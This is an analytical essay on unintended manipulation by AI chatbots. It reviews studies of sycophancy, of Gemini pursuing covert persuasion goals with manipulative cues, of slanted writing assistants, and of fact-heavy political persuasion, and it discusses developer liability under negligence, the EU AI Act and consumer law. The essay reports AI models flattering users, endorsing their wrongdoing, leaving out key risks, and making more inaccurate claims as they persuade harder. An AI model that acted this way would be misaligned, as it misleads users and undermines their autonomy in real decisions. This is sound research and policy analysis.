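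Even weak models can be more accurate than non-experts who overrule them. When participants in Steyvers and colleagues' multiple-choice experiments departed from the model's answer, they were right 33% of the time, while the model was right on 39% of those questions. The case for trusting newer models is stronger. According to Science Media Centre Spain's *The language models used by tools such as ChatGPT fail to identify users' erroneous beliefs*, the most recent of 24 models in a 2025 study were more than 90% reliable at telling true facts from false ones. Someone who refuses to believe a chatbot about an ordinary matter of fact may end up less well informed.

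Pritchard, in *Generative AI is untrustworthy*, argues that generative AI is an unsafe source of information, so trusting it does not give us knowledge. A source is unsafe, roughly, if someone who believes it could easily have ended up with a false belief. Simon similarly regards correct answers from generative AI as luck. These verdicts seem too general. A current model could easily be wrong about which car a minor character drives in an obscure film, but not about the boiling point of water. It makes more sense to ask which questions a model answers reliably.

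### When is deference warranted?

Lange accepts that some AI systems deserve strong deference by default, but thinks their output should add to a person's own reasons, not replace them. A user should hold back from deferring if the question is outside the area where the system has proved reliable, if the system shows bias or recurring errors, if an equally reliable source disagrees, or if she has relevant information that the system probably didn't consider. Marchal and colleagues ask for competence that people can verify, falsifiability, and intellectually virtuous behaviour. In practice, users would be able to check a model's claims, and the model would be honest about its limits.

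By these standards, the payroll worker could reasonably rely on a good model for the closure rate of new firms, especially if it linked to the figures. She has much less reason to rely on it about whether to resign, because she knows things about her own life that the model doesn't. A chatbot also can't easily tell when users are mistaken about themselves. The study of 24 models found that they had trouble recognising false beliefs that users introduced with "I believe that".

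A model can't build up a record of being right about contested values, such as whether security matters more than independence, because there is no agreed answer to check it against. A chatbot can still help by explaining what each choice would involve, but its preference deserves no special authority. A neutral tone doesn't prevent undue trust and may increase it. *When AI Takes Sides on Questions of Faith* (2026) suggests that the dispassionate, factual style of many chatbots could make them more persuasive on whether to change religion, which is probably not what developers intend.

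Personal experience with a chatbot is often poor evidence of its reliability. In another experiment by Jones and colleagues, participants had four conversations with an AI adviser that was either always right or always wrong. The adviser then argued against an answer that they had got right and felt very sure of. When participants had learned the correct answer after each conversation, the adviser that had been right talked 67% of them out of their answer, and the one that had been wrong 21%. Without that feedback, participants had not learned which kind of adviser they had, and the figures were 38% and 48%, a difference that could be due to chance.

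Jones and colleagues mention career advice as a case where feedback comes late. A user who finds out within minutes whether a chatbot's code runs can learn how far to trust its code. The payroll worker gets no such quick feedback, and even once she knows how her business did, she won't know how much the advice affected the result. For questions like hers, evidence of reliability has to come from systematic tests.

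### How trust changes the effect of a slant

An exaggeration that is harmless to a sceptic can badly mislead someone who trusts the source. In the earlier example, the woman gives her business a 20% chance of lasting five years, when her informed estimate would be 40%. If the chatbot's reply suggests 90% and she treats it like a salesman's pitch, moving only 30% of the way towards that figure, she ends up at 41%, very close to her informed estimate. If she defers to it completely, she ends up at 90%.

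An honest reply of 40% would instead give the woman who defers the right estimate but move the sceptic only to 26%. No single degree of exaggeration suits both readers, and a developer that wants people to trust its model can't excuse a slant by saying that sensible people will discount it. This adds to Tarsney's case for holding AI to stricter standards than people.

Home buyers would forgive a mild slant in an estate agent's advice. The same slant exploits people's trust when it comes from a source they consult because they think it is neutral, even if nobody intended this. Making a model more accurate could worsen the problem on questions where it is still slanted, because people who have learned to trust it on facts may also trust its advice.

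### Whose fault is misplaced trust?

Users bear some of the responsibility. The payroll worker could have taken a minute to ask what the main risks were, and she knew that the chatbot had no information about what was in her bank account. People can also be more careful when they have a reason to be. When Marcoccia and colleagues added the ten-cent stakes, participants consulted the AI on 4.9 of the six questions instead of 5.4 and answered somewhat more accurately.

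In one of Jones and colleagues' experiments, participants read that the adviser might be wrong and that they should think critically. They also saw the correct answer after each conversation. Yet an AI adviser that had been wrong four times in a row still won 61% of the final conversations, compared with about 40% expected by chance. These conversations were about the questions participants felt least sure of. A line at the bottom of the screen saying that a chatbot can make mistakes is therefore unlikely to be enough to prevent misplaced trust, particularly when users rarely find out which answers were wrong.

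It makes little sense to blame the model itself if it has no intentions and can't answer for what it does, though we can still call its reply bad advice.

Most of the fault therefore seems to lie with the developer, and some with a deployer that presents a general chatbot as an expert, such as a career expert. Developers shape how confident a model sounds and how long its answers are, and they can test whether either correlates with accuracy. Steyvers and colleagues narrowed the gap between people's confidence and the model's accuracy by matching a few words to information the model already had. A developer that could do something similar and chose not to would have little reason to blame its users for believing what they read.

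## Do these habits change what people believe and do?

A slanted reply that everyone ignores does little damage, even if it badly breaks the norms of good influence. The payroll worker, for example, might read the line about courage and carry on with her job. To measure the effects of such replies, researchers have to show them to people and compare the results with those from a different reply or no reply. In most of these experiments, the researchers instructed the model to push people in some direction, so the results are weaker evidence about default behaviour than the headlines suggest. The most direct evidence about defaults comes from research on sycophancy.

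### How often models take the user's side

Someone asked whether it was all right to hang their rubbish on a tree in a park that had no bins. The top-voted answer on Reddit said that visitors were expected to take their rubbish home. GPT-4o called the person's intention to clean up "commendable" and said it was unfortunate that the park hadn't provided bins. The Decoder took this example from *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence*, by Myra Cheng and colleagues, published as a preprint in October 2025 and in *Science* in March 2026.

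Cheng and colleagues tested 11 models between March and August 2025, including GPT-5, GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 3.7 and DeepSeek-V3. They didn't ask any model to be agreeable. They measured how many of the replies that took a clear position on what the user had done or planned to do endorsed the action, as a share of those replies.

| Prompts | Human rate of endorsement | Models' average |
|---|---|---|
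| 3,027 requests for personal advice | 39% | 48 points higher |
| 2,000 Reddit posts whose authors the community had judged to be in the wrong | 0%, because of how the researchers chose the posts | 51% |
| 6,560 statements about possibly harmful acts, such as copying a supervisor's signature onto some work | No comparison | 47% |

The paper's headline figure is that models affirm users' actions 49% more often than humans do. This seems to be the average of the three results, which would make it a gap in percentage points rather than a ratio. If so, models endorsed the user's action about 87% of the time for requests like the payroll worker's, compared with 39% for people.

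These rates leave out replies that took no clear position. For the advice requests, a typical model took a clear position in only about 885 of its 3,027 replies. Cheng and colleagues tried various ways of counting the unclear replies and report that models still endorsed users far more than people did.

The Reddit result is harder to interpret. The models had to give a verdict without any explanation, and the community had judged every poster in the set to be in the wrong. A model that answered at random would have sided with half of them. Without a matching set of posters judged to be in the right, we can't tell how much of the 51% comes from leniency and how much from a poor grasp of what Reddit users think. The advice requests don't have this problem, so they are better evidence that models lean towards the user. All 11 models are now more than a year old, and at least some developers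 have since reduced sycophancy.

### What agreement does to people

Cheng and colleagues then ran three experiments with 2,405 Americans. The preprint covered two of them, with 1,604 participants, and the journal version added the third.

In the first, 804 people imagined themselves in one of four disputes from Reddit, such as a quarrel over household chores. The community had judged the author of each post to be in the wrong, but GPT-4o had sided with the author. Some participants read GPT-4o's reply, lightly edited. Others read a version that GPT-4o had rewritten to follow the critical human answer. Participants wrote a message to the other person in the dispute, then rated how right they had been and how willing they were to apologise, make things better or change their behaviour.

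The added experiment used the same texts but told some of the 801 participants that a person had written the reply. In the last experiment, 800 people recalled a conflict from their own lives and discussed it with a chatbot for eight rounds. The table shows the difference, on a seven-point scale, between people who got the sycophantic replies and those who got the critical ones.

| Experiment | How right people felt | Willingness to repair the conflict |
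|---|---|---|
| Imagined conflict, warm or neutral tone | +2.04 (up 62%) | −1.45 (down 28%) |
| Imagined conflict, supposedly human or AI adviser | +1.53 (up 43%) | −1.03 (down 21%) |
| Real conflict, live chat | +1.04 (up 25%) | −0.49 (down 10%) |

The messages to the other person differed in a similar way. Of the people who had read the critical reply, 75% apologised or admitted fault, compared with 50% of those who had read the sycophantic one.

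People also rated the sycophantic replies 9–15% higher in quality, trusted the adviser's competence and integrity 6–9% more, and were 13% more likely to say they would return with similar questions. These differences are modest, but they give a company that trains on users' ratings a reason to keep its models sycophantic.

Neither a warm tone nor the supposed author made a difference to how right people felt. People trusted the adviser less when they thought it was an AI, but its agreement affected them just as much. The effect was stronger among those who considered the adviser objective, and it held across ages, personalities and levels of experience with AI.

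The sycophantic replies were also less likely to mention the other person in the conflict or consider their point of view. This omission may explain part of the effect, though the analysis was exploratory. The reply to the payroll worker similarly left out closure rates. In both cases, the reader gets nothing false but lacks the consideration most likely to change her mind.

The first two experiments come close to testing default behaviour, because GPT-4o wrote the sycophantic text without being asked to flatter anyone. The live chat is a less direct test, because the researchers instructed one version of GPT-4o to treat the user's actions as "reasonable, justified, and morally acceptable" and the other to treat them as the opposite. They did check, though, that the first version endorsed users about as often as commercial chatbots do.

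Neither version of the chatbot could tell who had been in the right. Some of the participants who became more confident may have been right to, and the critical version presumably told some blameless people that they had behaved badly. The live chat therefore shows that a chatbot can change how people judge their own conduct, but not that agreement made those judgements worse. Judgements about the imagined conflicts could be compared with the Reddit verdict, although it reflects the norms of one American-leaning forum.

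None of the experiments had a neutral reply for comparison, because people tended to read neutral replies as approval. Part of the gap could therefore come from criticism making people more apologetic rather than flattery making them less so. The experiments also measured only people's intentions within minutes of the reply, not whether they went on to apologise.

### A covert goal without a script

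Sycophantic replies mostly push people further in a direction they already favour. In *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (March 2026), Canfer Akbulut and colleagues at Google DeepMind instead tested whether Gemini 3 Pro could move people towards a position the researchers had chosen. The study covers 10,101 participants in the United States, the United Kingdom and India.

Each participant first gave a view on a public policy, how to divide money between a safe fund and a risky one, or which of two food supplements was better. About a third then read information cards that favoured one side. The rest discussed the question with Gemini for at least five rounds. Afterwards, participants gave their view again and had a chance to act on it, for example by signing a petition or giving up part of their bonus. The funds, supplements and campaign groups were invented.

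Gemini had a covert goal in all these conversations, unlike the payroll worker's chatbot. In the "explicit" condition, researchers instructed it to pursue the goal with particular manipulative cues, such as appeals to guilt or false urgency. In the "non-explicit" condition, they gave it the goal, told it not to deceive anyone or invent information, and left the method open. The second condition therefore tests whether a model uses manipulative methods without being told to, but it can't show whether a model would adopt a manipulative aim on its own.

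Akbulut and colleagues counted eight kinds of manipulative cue in the conversations about policy. At least one appeared in 30.3% of Gemini's replies when it was told to use them and in 8.8% when it wasn't. In a separate run with simulated participants, one version of Gemini had no side to argue for and only had to help the participant decide. Cues appeared in 1.9% of its replies, compared with 22.3% and 64.5% for the versions that had a side.

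That 1.9% is the study's closest figure for default behaviour, and it is reassuringly low. But the eight cues don't include flattery, one-sided evidence or unearned confidence, which are the main faults in the reply to the payroll worker. The software that detected the cues was also only 57% accurate on a set of borderline examples, compared with about 95% on clear ones.

The percentages below show how many of the participants who began on the opposite side from the cards or from Gemini changed sides. They are calculated from the study's counts.

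| Subject | Slanted cards | Gemini with a goal | Gemini told to manipulate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public policy | 31% | 46% | 49% |
| Finance | 35% | 62% | 65% |
| Health | 46% | 41% | 55% |

On public policy, Gemini used more than three times as many manipulative cues when told to use them, but its effect on people was not significantly different. In finance, the version told to use these cues also changed about as many minds as the version that wasn't, but it was better at strengthening preferences people already had.

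On health, by contrast, the version told to manipulate changed more minds than the version with only a goal, which did no better than the cards at changing minds and worse at strengthening existing preferences. Akbulut and colleagues suggest that Gemini's safety training may have made it stilted on medical subjects, since participants found it more repetitive and less knowledgeable there. The health cards were also unusually persuasive, perhaps because they were written as reviews from other users.

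Actions changed less than opinions did. About 40% of people signed a petition after talking to either version of Gemini, compared with 34% after reading the cards. In finance, 60–62% staked their bonus on their chosen investments, compared with 52%. Gemini had no reliable effect on donations to campaign groups or on buying a trial of a supplement.

In the study, people changed their minds less in conversations where Gemini appealed to fear or guilt, and more in conversations where it disparaged another group or cast doubt on people and institutions around the user. These are only correlations, which Akbulut and colleagues didn't correct for the number of comparisons, and they don't show that manipulative cues are ineffective. Gemini may have appealed to fear because someone was already resisting.

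The study does support counting cues and measuring effects separately. A chatbot that uses few recognisable tricks can still change many minds if it argues for one side throughout. The results also varied by country, with participants in India differing significantly from those in Britain or America in 22 of 24 comparisons. It would therefore be risky to generalise from the British and American volunteers who supply most of the field's evidence.

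### Opinions that shift while people write

Persuasion is harder to notice when a writing assistant finishes people's sentences than when a chatbot makes a case in conversation. In *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views*, Jakesch, Bhat and colleagues (2023) asked 1,506 people to write a post about whether social media is good for society. Some used an assistant set up to favour one answer.

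Waldron (2023) reports in *Writing with AI help can shift your opinions* that people who wrote with the slanted assistant were twice as likely to produce a paragraph that agreed with it. They were also more likely to express the same opinion in a survey afterwards. Bengio and colleagues report that beliefs shifted by 13 percentage points after about five minutes of writing, and that fewer than 30% of participants detected the slant.

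*Biased AI Writing Assistants Shift Users’ Attitudes on Societal Issues*, a larger 2026 study by some of the same researchers, confirmed the effect with 2,582 people. They wrote about subjects including standardised testing, the death penalty and voting rights for people with felony convictions, according to Science News' *AI auto-complete may subtly shape views on social issues*. Their attitudes moved towards the assistant's position, and most didn't realise the assistant was biased. Suggestions shown while people wrote had more effect than similar material they only read.

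One partial explanation is that people come to believe what they have written themselves. Someone who accepts half a sentence in favour of the death penalty has to finish it, and ends up arguing for the death penalty in her own words. But PsyPost's *AI autocomplete suggestions covertly change how users think about important topics* reports that views shifted by nearly half a point on a five-point scale, and that the shift also appeared among the roughly 30% of participants who accepted no suggestions. Seeing the suggestions may have been enough to change which considerations came to mind.

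The researchers deliberately gave the assistants in these experiments a consistent slant, so the results don't measure the effect of an ordinary writing assistant. They are still relevant to unwitting manipulation because no assistant is perfectly neutral. *Reactive Writers* (2026) points out that even models that seem neutral carry political and moral biases, and that any assistant has to suggest some framings or examples over others. An everyday slant is probably weaker than the ones in the experiments and probably affects each person less, but it would reach far more people.

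### Persuading with facts

The audit of spontaneous persuasion found that models rely heavily on logic and evidence. The results of the largest experiment on AI persuasion are less encouraging.

In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) had 76,977 British adults discuss political issues with one of 19 models. The researchers instructed the models to persuade people and varied the method. With the plain instruction to be as persuasive as possible, the models moved opinions by 8.3 points on a 100-point scale, compared with a control group. When told to concentrate on facts and evidence, they moved opinions by 10.6 points. Telling stories was less persuasive than giving facts, and appealing to the listener's moral values was less persuasive than the plain instruction.

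Across methods, each additional checkable claim was associated with about 0.3 points more persuasion. The March 2025 version of GPT-4o made more than 25 such claims per conversation when told to use facts, and fewer than ten otherwise. A typical conversation lasted nine minutes, so 25 claims would be nearly three a minute. Few people could check claims that quickly, or even think each one through. An argument made of relevant facts can therefore still violate the norm of leaving people room to deliberate.

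The models' factual claims also became less accurate as they made more of them. Overall, 81% of the models' claims were more accurate than not. But when GPT-4o concentrated on facts, its share fell from 78% to 62%. GPT-4.5's share fell from 70% to 56% in one experiment and from 82% to 72% in another.

The false claims may not be what persuaded people. When Hackenburg and colleagues told one model, Llama 3.1 405B, to make things up, it produced somewhat more inaccurate claims but was no more persuasive. Inaccurate claims also didn't predict persuasion once the researchers controlled for the total number of claims. The inaccuracy looks like a by-product of making many claims, perhaps because a model that has to keep supplying them runs out of accurate ones.

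The models had instructions to persuade, so the experiment doesn't measure what they do by default, but one comparison is still relevant to unwitting influence. The March 2025 version of GPT-4o moved people 3.5 points further than the August 2024 version, and its share of accurate claims was about 12.5 points lower. The two versions are thought to be the same size and to differ only in post-training. Nothing suggests that OpenAI was trying to make its model better at political argument, yet persuasiveness rose more than Hackenburg and colleagues would expect from training a model with a hundred times as much computing power. A developer can apparently change how persuasive its model is without meaning to, and won't know unless it measures persuasiveness.

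Giving the models personal information, such as a participant's earlier opinions or political leanings, made much less difference, adding only 0.4 points on average. On political issues at least, a general argument seems to work nearly as well as one written for a particular person.

### Correcting false beliefs

The same ability can leave people better informed. Bengio and colleagues summarise a 2024 experiment in which Costello and colleagues used GPT-4 to try to talk 2,190 people out of a conspiracy theory they believed. After three rounds of conversation, their belief fell by 16.5 percentage points, and the effect was still there two months later.

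In one conversation, a participant argued that burning jet fuel could not have melted the steel in the World Trade Center. GPT-4 agreed that jet fuel burns at too low a temperature to melt steel, but explained that steel doesn't have to melt for a building to fall, because it loses about half its strength at 650 °C. This is close to a model case of rational persuasion, because GPT-4 conceded what was true in the participant's argument and supplied the missing fact.

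The conversations about economics in DiGiuseppe and Robison's experiment had a similar effect. A rule against all AI persuasion would prohibit these conversations along with the harmful ones.

But the good results depended on instructions too. The researchers told GPT-4 to reduce people's belief in the conspiracy theory. Without that instruction, a chatbot might correct the physics, or it might praise the user for asking hard questions and move on. These good results are therefore no better evidence about default behaviour than the harmful results from instructed persuasion.

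It's also unclear, as Bengio and colleagues note, whether AI systems are equally able to instil true and false beliefs. The conspiracy experiment shows that people respond to good reasons, but many participants in Hackenburg and colleagues' experiment also responded to reasons that only looked good.

### How much of this applies to ordinary use?

The experiments differ most in what the researchers told the model to do, and in how long they followed people afterwards.

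| Effect on people | Instruction to the model | Last measurement |
|---|---|---|
| More certain of being right in an imagined conflict | None for the sycophantic reply | Same session |
| More certain of being right in a real conflict | Treat the user as justified | Same session |
| New views on policies and investments | Promote one side, with or without manipulative cues | Same session |
| New views after writing with an assistant | Favour one side | Same session |
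| New political opinions | Persuade | One month |
| Less belief in a conspiracy theory | Reduce the belief | Two months |

There is good evidence that, by default, the models of 2025 endorsed users' actions much more than people did. There is reasonable evidence that such replies make people surer of themselves and less willing to make amends, at least in imagined conflicts and for a few minutes. Several large experiments, some with long-lasting effects, provide much stronger evidence that chatbots can change people's minds when instructed to. But these experiments don't measure how often ordinary replies change minds.

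In Hackenburg and colleagues' experiment, 36–42% of the change produced by talking to GPT-4o remained after a month. The effect on conspiracy beliefs held up better over a longer period, possibly because a specific fact is easier to retain than a general lean towards a policy. Nobody has published a comparable follow-up for the sycophancy experiments, so we don't know whether people who felt vindicated cooled down and apologised within days.

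Outside the laboratory, Bengio and colleagues find little systematic evidence that AI manipulation is widespread or more effective than manipulation by humans. They suggest that its effects may be weaker there because mistakes have more serious consequences and people hear competing views. The payroll worker, for example, could lose a salary, and she can also ask her sister. But people who want help with a decision may be easier to influence. The payroll worker chose to ask the chatbot for advice, while participants in political experiments were paid to discuss subjects they may not have cared about.

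Bengio and colleagues also mention users who developed strong emotional dependence or delusions after extended conversations with chatbots, and some who took their own lives, though investigations into these cases continue. Individual cases can reveal a danger that no ethical experiment could reproduce, but they can't show how common it is or whether the same person would have come to harm without the chatbot.

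The largest gap in the evidence concerns months of ordinary use, in which the same person asks the same model many questions. Small effects might add up. If each monthly conversation moved someone 10 points in the same direction, and 40% of the accumulated shift remained by the next one, the shift would be 14 points after the second conversation and 15.6 after the third, and would level off just below 17. With weekly conversations, more of the shift would presumably remain each time, so the total could be considerably larger.

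This calculation assumes that every conversation is as effective as the first. People might learn to discount praise from a chatbot that praises every plan, as they would with a friend who did the same. Or they might come to trust it more, since participants in the sycophancy experiments trusted the agreeable adviser more after a single exchange.

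## Who answers for manipulation that no one intended?

If the payroll worker resigns and her business fails, she may want to know who is responsible for the advice. She could be asking whether anyone wronged her, whether anyone is to blame, or who should put things right. When someone manipulates on purpose, that person is usually the answer to all three questions. A salesman who lies about a car wrongs the buyer, deserves blame and owes her a refund.

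Someone can be responsible for repairing a harm without being at fault for it. Suppose a delivery van's brakes fail a week after a proper service, and the van rolls through a neighbour's fence. Nobody was careless, but most people would expect the owner to pay for the fence, because he keeps the van and profits from it.

The payroll worker has a fair complaint because the chatbot's reply broke several norms of good influence. Whether anyone is to blame depends on what the developer and the deployer knew or should have known. But the developer can have a duty to put things right even if nobody is to blame.

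### What putting it right involves

The most obvious repair is to change the model so that the next person who asks learns how many new firms close. OpenAI did something similar when it withdrew the sycophantic GPT-4o update and publicly explained what had happened, without first having to establish that a particular employee had been careless.

Compensation is harder because it depends on what would have happened otherwise. Suppose 20 out of 100 people in her position would resign after a balanced reply and 25 after the slanted one, and the slanted reply deters nobody from resigning. The slant then accounts for 5 of the 25 resignations, so there is a 20% chance that it caused any particular one. Civil courts commonly ask whether the defendant more likely than not caused the loss. By that standard, all 25 people would lose their cases, including the five who resigned because of the slant.

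A developer could therefore cause large total losses without owing anyone damages. This is a good reason for regulators to require developers to fix the model instead of relying on users to sue.

The law sometimes requires compensation without fault. A 2024 EU directive makes manufacturers liable for harm from defective products, including software, even if they were not careless. It applies to products that reach the market after 9 December 2026. It covers injuries, including medically recognised psychological harm, and property damage, but not a lost salary alone.

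### Negligence and recklessness

Negligence means failing to take reasonable care against a risk that one should have foreseen. Recklessness means knowing about a risk and taking it without good reason. Neither requires wanting the bad result, so both can apply to manipulation that nobody intended.

In 1947, the American judge Learned Hand proposed a simple test of reasonable care. Someone who skips a precaution is negligent if

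B < P × L

where B is the cost of the precaution, P is the probability of the loss without it, and L is the size of the loss.

Suppose 5 million people a year ask a chatbot whether to leave their jobs, and a slant in its replies leads one in a thousand to resign who would have stayed with fuller information. If each of them loses $5,000, the expected loss is $25 million a year. Under Hand's test, a developer that could find and remove the slant for $2 million would be negligent not to. If the slant misled only one person in 100,000, the expected loss would be $250,000, and the test would not require the developer to spend $2 million.

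A friend with the same slant who advises ten people would cause an expected loss of only $50, so nobody would expect him to spend a week studying business closures first. Developers therefore have a duty, because of their systems' scale, to test for tendencies that would be forgivable in a person. But they won't know the probability until they have run some tests, and the formula leaves out damage to people's autonomy that doesn't cost them money.

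Deployers also have duties, because they know more about the setting. A company that offers a general chatbot as a career adviser knows that its users are making large decisions, and it can test typical questions before launch. If the chatbot never asks about savings, the company would be careless not to notice. But it can't retrain another company's model, so its duty may be limited to changing the instructions, warning users, reporting the fault or choosing a different model.

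### What changes when a company knows

Suppose the developer's own tests show that the model usually leaves out the risks when people ask about quitting their jobs, and the company releases it anyway. Even if nobody at the company wants anyone to resign, the manipulation is no longer wholly unwitting, because someone knew about the tendency and decided to let users bear the risk. If the company also kept the tendency because users rated those replies highly, its conduct would come close to intentional manipulation.

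It matters exactly what the company has learned. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* describes the methods behind the manipulation results that Google published with Gemini 3, so Google knows a good deal about what the model does when it has a covert goal. That is a reason to be careful about who can give it such goals, but it doesn't show that Gemini manipulates people who ask for ordinary advice. A developer could also know how often a model flatters people without knowing whether the flattery affects their decisions.

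If knowing about a risk increases a company's blame, the company has an incentive not to test for it. A negligence standard removes much of this incentive, since failing to look for a well-known risk is itself careless. OpenAI's failure to test the GPT-4o update for sycophancy was already hard to excuse. Now that the company has published its account of the episode, no large developer can plausibly claim that the risk is unforeseeable.

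Knowing about a slant doesn't oblige a developer to eliminate it completely. A developer that finds a slant in 8% of replies, reduces it to 1% and publishes both figures isn't reckless just because it knows about the remaining 1%. Removing the last cases might make the model so discouraging that the change does more harm than good.

### Is responsibility too spread out?

Many people contributed to the reply. Raters preferred some answers to others, engineers decided how strongly to train on those preferences, a manager compared return rates, and the deployer asked for a friendly tone. The payroll worker didn't ask about the risks. Since none of them did anything terrible, it may seem that nobody is responsible. This is sometimes called the problem of many hands.

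The argument shows at most that no individual deserves much blame. When a toy chokes children, we hold the company responsible without first identifying the engineer who chose the size of the parts. The company can be responsible because it could foresee the danger, controlled the design and benefited from the sales.

*Manipulation and the AI Act* argues that unintended manipulation is foreseeable, noting that Meta spent thousands of hours testing its celebrity chatbots before their launch in 2023, and that Microsoft withdrew its chatbot Tay within a day in 2016 after it began repeating Nazi propaganda. Companies clearly expect chatbots to go wrong, but expecting offensive output is different from expecting slanted career advice. The research on sycophancy is therefore better evidence that developers could foresee the problem in the job example.

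Control seems to be the strongest of the three grounds, since a duty to fix something is pointless for someone who can't fix it. Control also allows for shared responsibility. The *EU Commission Guidelines on Prohibited AI Practices Established by the AI Act* similarly expect each company to take the measures it is best placed to take, given its role and its control over the system. A developer has less control once it has published a model's weights, because it can't recall the copies, but it could still have tested the model before release.

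Benefiting from a chatbot is a weaker reason for responsibility by itself, since users benefit too. But it helps explain why a company that earns money from millions of conversations, rather than the few users who received bad advice, should pay for the tests and repairs.

### Article 5 of the EU AI Act

Laws that depend on intent can leave nobody to answer for a serious harm. *Manipulation and the AI Act* discusses a Belgian man who died by suicide after six weeks of intense conversations with a chatbot called Eliza. His widow believes he would still be alive if not for those conversations. Academics argued in an open letter that a person who had said the same things would have committed a crime. Proving that a chatbot had criminal intent would be very difficult, and its makers may not have intended any such harm.

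The EU's AI Act is less dependent on intent. Article 5(1)(a) prohibits a manipulative AI practice when all of these conditions hold:

- A company places an AI system on the market or puts it into service, or someone uses it.
- The system deploys subliminal techniques or "purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques".
- The techniques have "the objective, or the effect" of materially distorting behaviour. They must appreciably weaken people's ability to decide in an informed way and lead them to a decision they would not otherwise have made.
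- The result causes significant harm to someone, or is reasonably likely to.

The word "purposefully" seems to require a purpose, while "or the effect" seems to make purpose unnecessary. One way to reconcile them is to read "purposefully" as describing the technique and "the effect" as describing the distortion it causes. For example, a company might deliberately design a chatbot to guilt-trip users so they keep talking, without expecting anyone to lose sleep or get fired as a result. On this reading, the ban would not cover a habit that nobody chose.

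The drafting history supports a wider reading of the ban. According to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under the EU AI Act*, the original proposal covered only subliminal techniques and intended changes in behaviour. The European Parliament's amendments led to manipulative and deceptive techniques being added, and the final text also covers unintended effects. According to a recital (an explanatory passage at the start of the Act), the provider or deployer need not have intended significant harm. ("Provider" is the Act's term for the developer, or for a company that sells an AI system under its own name.) But a company can choose a technique on purpose without intending harm, so the recital doesn't fully settle what "purposefully" means.

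The European Commission adopts the wider reading. It considers a technique purposefully manipulative if the technique is designed to undermine people's free choice or "objectively" aims to do so, even if the system deploys it without any human intending it. For example, the Commission says a system might learn manipulation from training data that contains a lot of it, or because training on human feedback rewards manipulative answers.

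Manipulative behaviour that is "merely incidental" does not count as purposeful if the provider has taken appropriate measures against any significant harm that is reasonably likely. The Commission makes a similar allowance for false statements that a model produces by accident, particularly if the provider has warned users, built in safeguards and kept the system out of sensitive areas such as health. In practice, whether unintended manipulation counts as purposeful therefore depends on whether the provider took reasonable care.

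In another of the Commission's examples, a provider intends a well-being chatbot to encourage healthy habits, but the chatbot exploits some users' vulnerabilities and pushes them into excessive exercise without rest or water. If serious health problems are reasonably likely and the provider has not taken suitable precautions, the ban applies whatever the provider intended.

The Commission's broad reading of "purposefully" may not prevail. The Commission also says that the prohibitions should be interpreted narrowly because they carry the Act's highest fines, up to €35 million or 7% of a company's worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. The two positions are hard to reconcile. The guidelines are also not binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively, according to the European Commission's *Commission publishes the Guidelines on prohibited artificial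 intelligence (AI) practices* (2025).

### How much harm is significant?

Significant harm can be physical, psychological or financial. The European Commission recommends considering how severe and lasting the harm is, whether it can be reversed, how many people it affects and how vulnerable they are. But the effect on each individual must be material and significant. A million trivial harms would therefore not be enough, even though the total harm could be large.

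The European Union explicitly counts harms that accumulate over time, but *Manipulation and the AI Act* doubts that the law will prevent the damage that long conversations can do. A chatbot might reinforce someone's low mood over months without any single message looking important, and telling the person that they are talking to a machine may not help. The obstacle is probably evidence more than the law's wording, because an authority would have to show a plausible link from the chatbot's techniques to the person's behaviour and then to the harm. Factors in the person's life that the provider could neither foresee nor control don't count against the provider.

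### What is in force in December 2026?

The EU AI Act's ban on harmful manipulation has applied since 2 February 2025. The *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), which amended the Act in July, postponed many rules for high-risk systems but left this ban unchanged.

The EU's AI Office is now solely responsible for enforcement for most systems in which the same company developed both the model and the product, as with OpenAI and ChatGPT. If another company builds a career adviser on OpenAI's model, national authorities will normally supervise it.

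Developers of general-purpose models can also sign a voluntary code of practice, which requires them to assess their most advanced models for systemic risks, including harmful manipulation. According to *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation*, both the code and Article 5 define manipulation mainly by its harmful outcomes. The researchers also measure manipulative behaviour itself, partly because developers can observe it before release and partly because it may predict harmful outcomes. They count outcomes that fall short of significant harm too, since small harms to individuals may add up to a large harm to society.

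According to the European Union, a company that signs such a code is not presumed to comply with the law, but it can rely on an approved code to help show that it meets its obligations. A signatory that tests its model for large-scale political manipulation could still miss a tendency to flatter people who are thinking of quitting their jobs.

### Why consumer law doesn't need intent

Consumer protection law exists mainly to protect buyers, not to punish bad intent. If a label misleads customers about what is in a jar, they lose the same amount whether the company lied or made a mistake, and the company is the one that can correct the label. Requiring proof of intent would also reward businesses for not finding out how customers understand their claims.

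The EU's Unfair Commercial Practices Directive prohibits misleading and aggressive practices that are likely to make an average consumer take a "transactional decision" they would not otherwise have taken. The European Commission explains that an authority doesn't have to prove that anyone's behaviour changed. Even accurate information can be misleading if the way a company presents it distorts the decision, which is close to the complaint about the job reply. The directive also doesn't require significant harm.

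Similarly, the US Federal Trade Commission asks whether a statement, omission or practice is likely to mislead reasonable consumers about something that matters to their choices, and does not have to prove that anyone intended to deceive them.

These rules suit a chatbot that recommends its owner's products or a companion app that pleads with users not to leave. They are less useful for general advice, because the consumer's decision normally has to concern a product or service, and a decision to leave a job does not. The payroll worker would have a better case if the company had advertised the chatbot as an impartial career expert and she had paid for it because of that claim.

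### Applying the rules to the job reply

The reply has a reasonable chance of counting as a manipulative or deceptive technique under Article 5, at least as the European Commission reads it. The compliment may have survived training because it made raters less critical. The Commission's examples of subliminal techniques also include "misdirection", which means drawing attention to some content so that people miss other content. Presenting the satisfaction surveys without the closure rates might have that effect.

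The distortion is less certain. The Commission says an informed decision requires knowing the risks and benefits of each option, and the reply gave her only the benefits. But she could have asked about the risks, talked to her sister or slept on it. In the Commission's view, lawful persuasion includes minor influences, as well as open appeals to reason and emotion that come with accurate and relevant information.

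Significant harm is the hardest condition to meet. Losing a secure salary could ruin someone with no savings, but most people who read such a reply won't resign, and some of those who do will find another job or succeed in business. A regulator would need evidence that the model's advice regularly leads to serious losses. Milder cases, such as praise for a mediocre essay or a closing question that keeps someone chatting for another minute, would fall far short of significant harm.

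Changing the facts of the example changes who is to blame and which rules might apply.

| Case | Blame | Article 5 | EU consumer law |
|---|---|---|---|
| The developer tested carefully and missed the slant | Little or none | Very unlikely | Unlikely, since she bought nothing on the chatbot's advice |
| The developer found the slant and released the model anyway | The developer was reckless | Possible, if serious losses were likely | Possible, if it advertised balanced advice |
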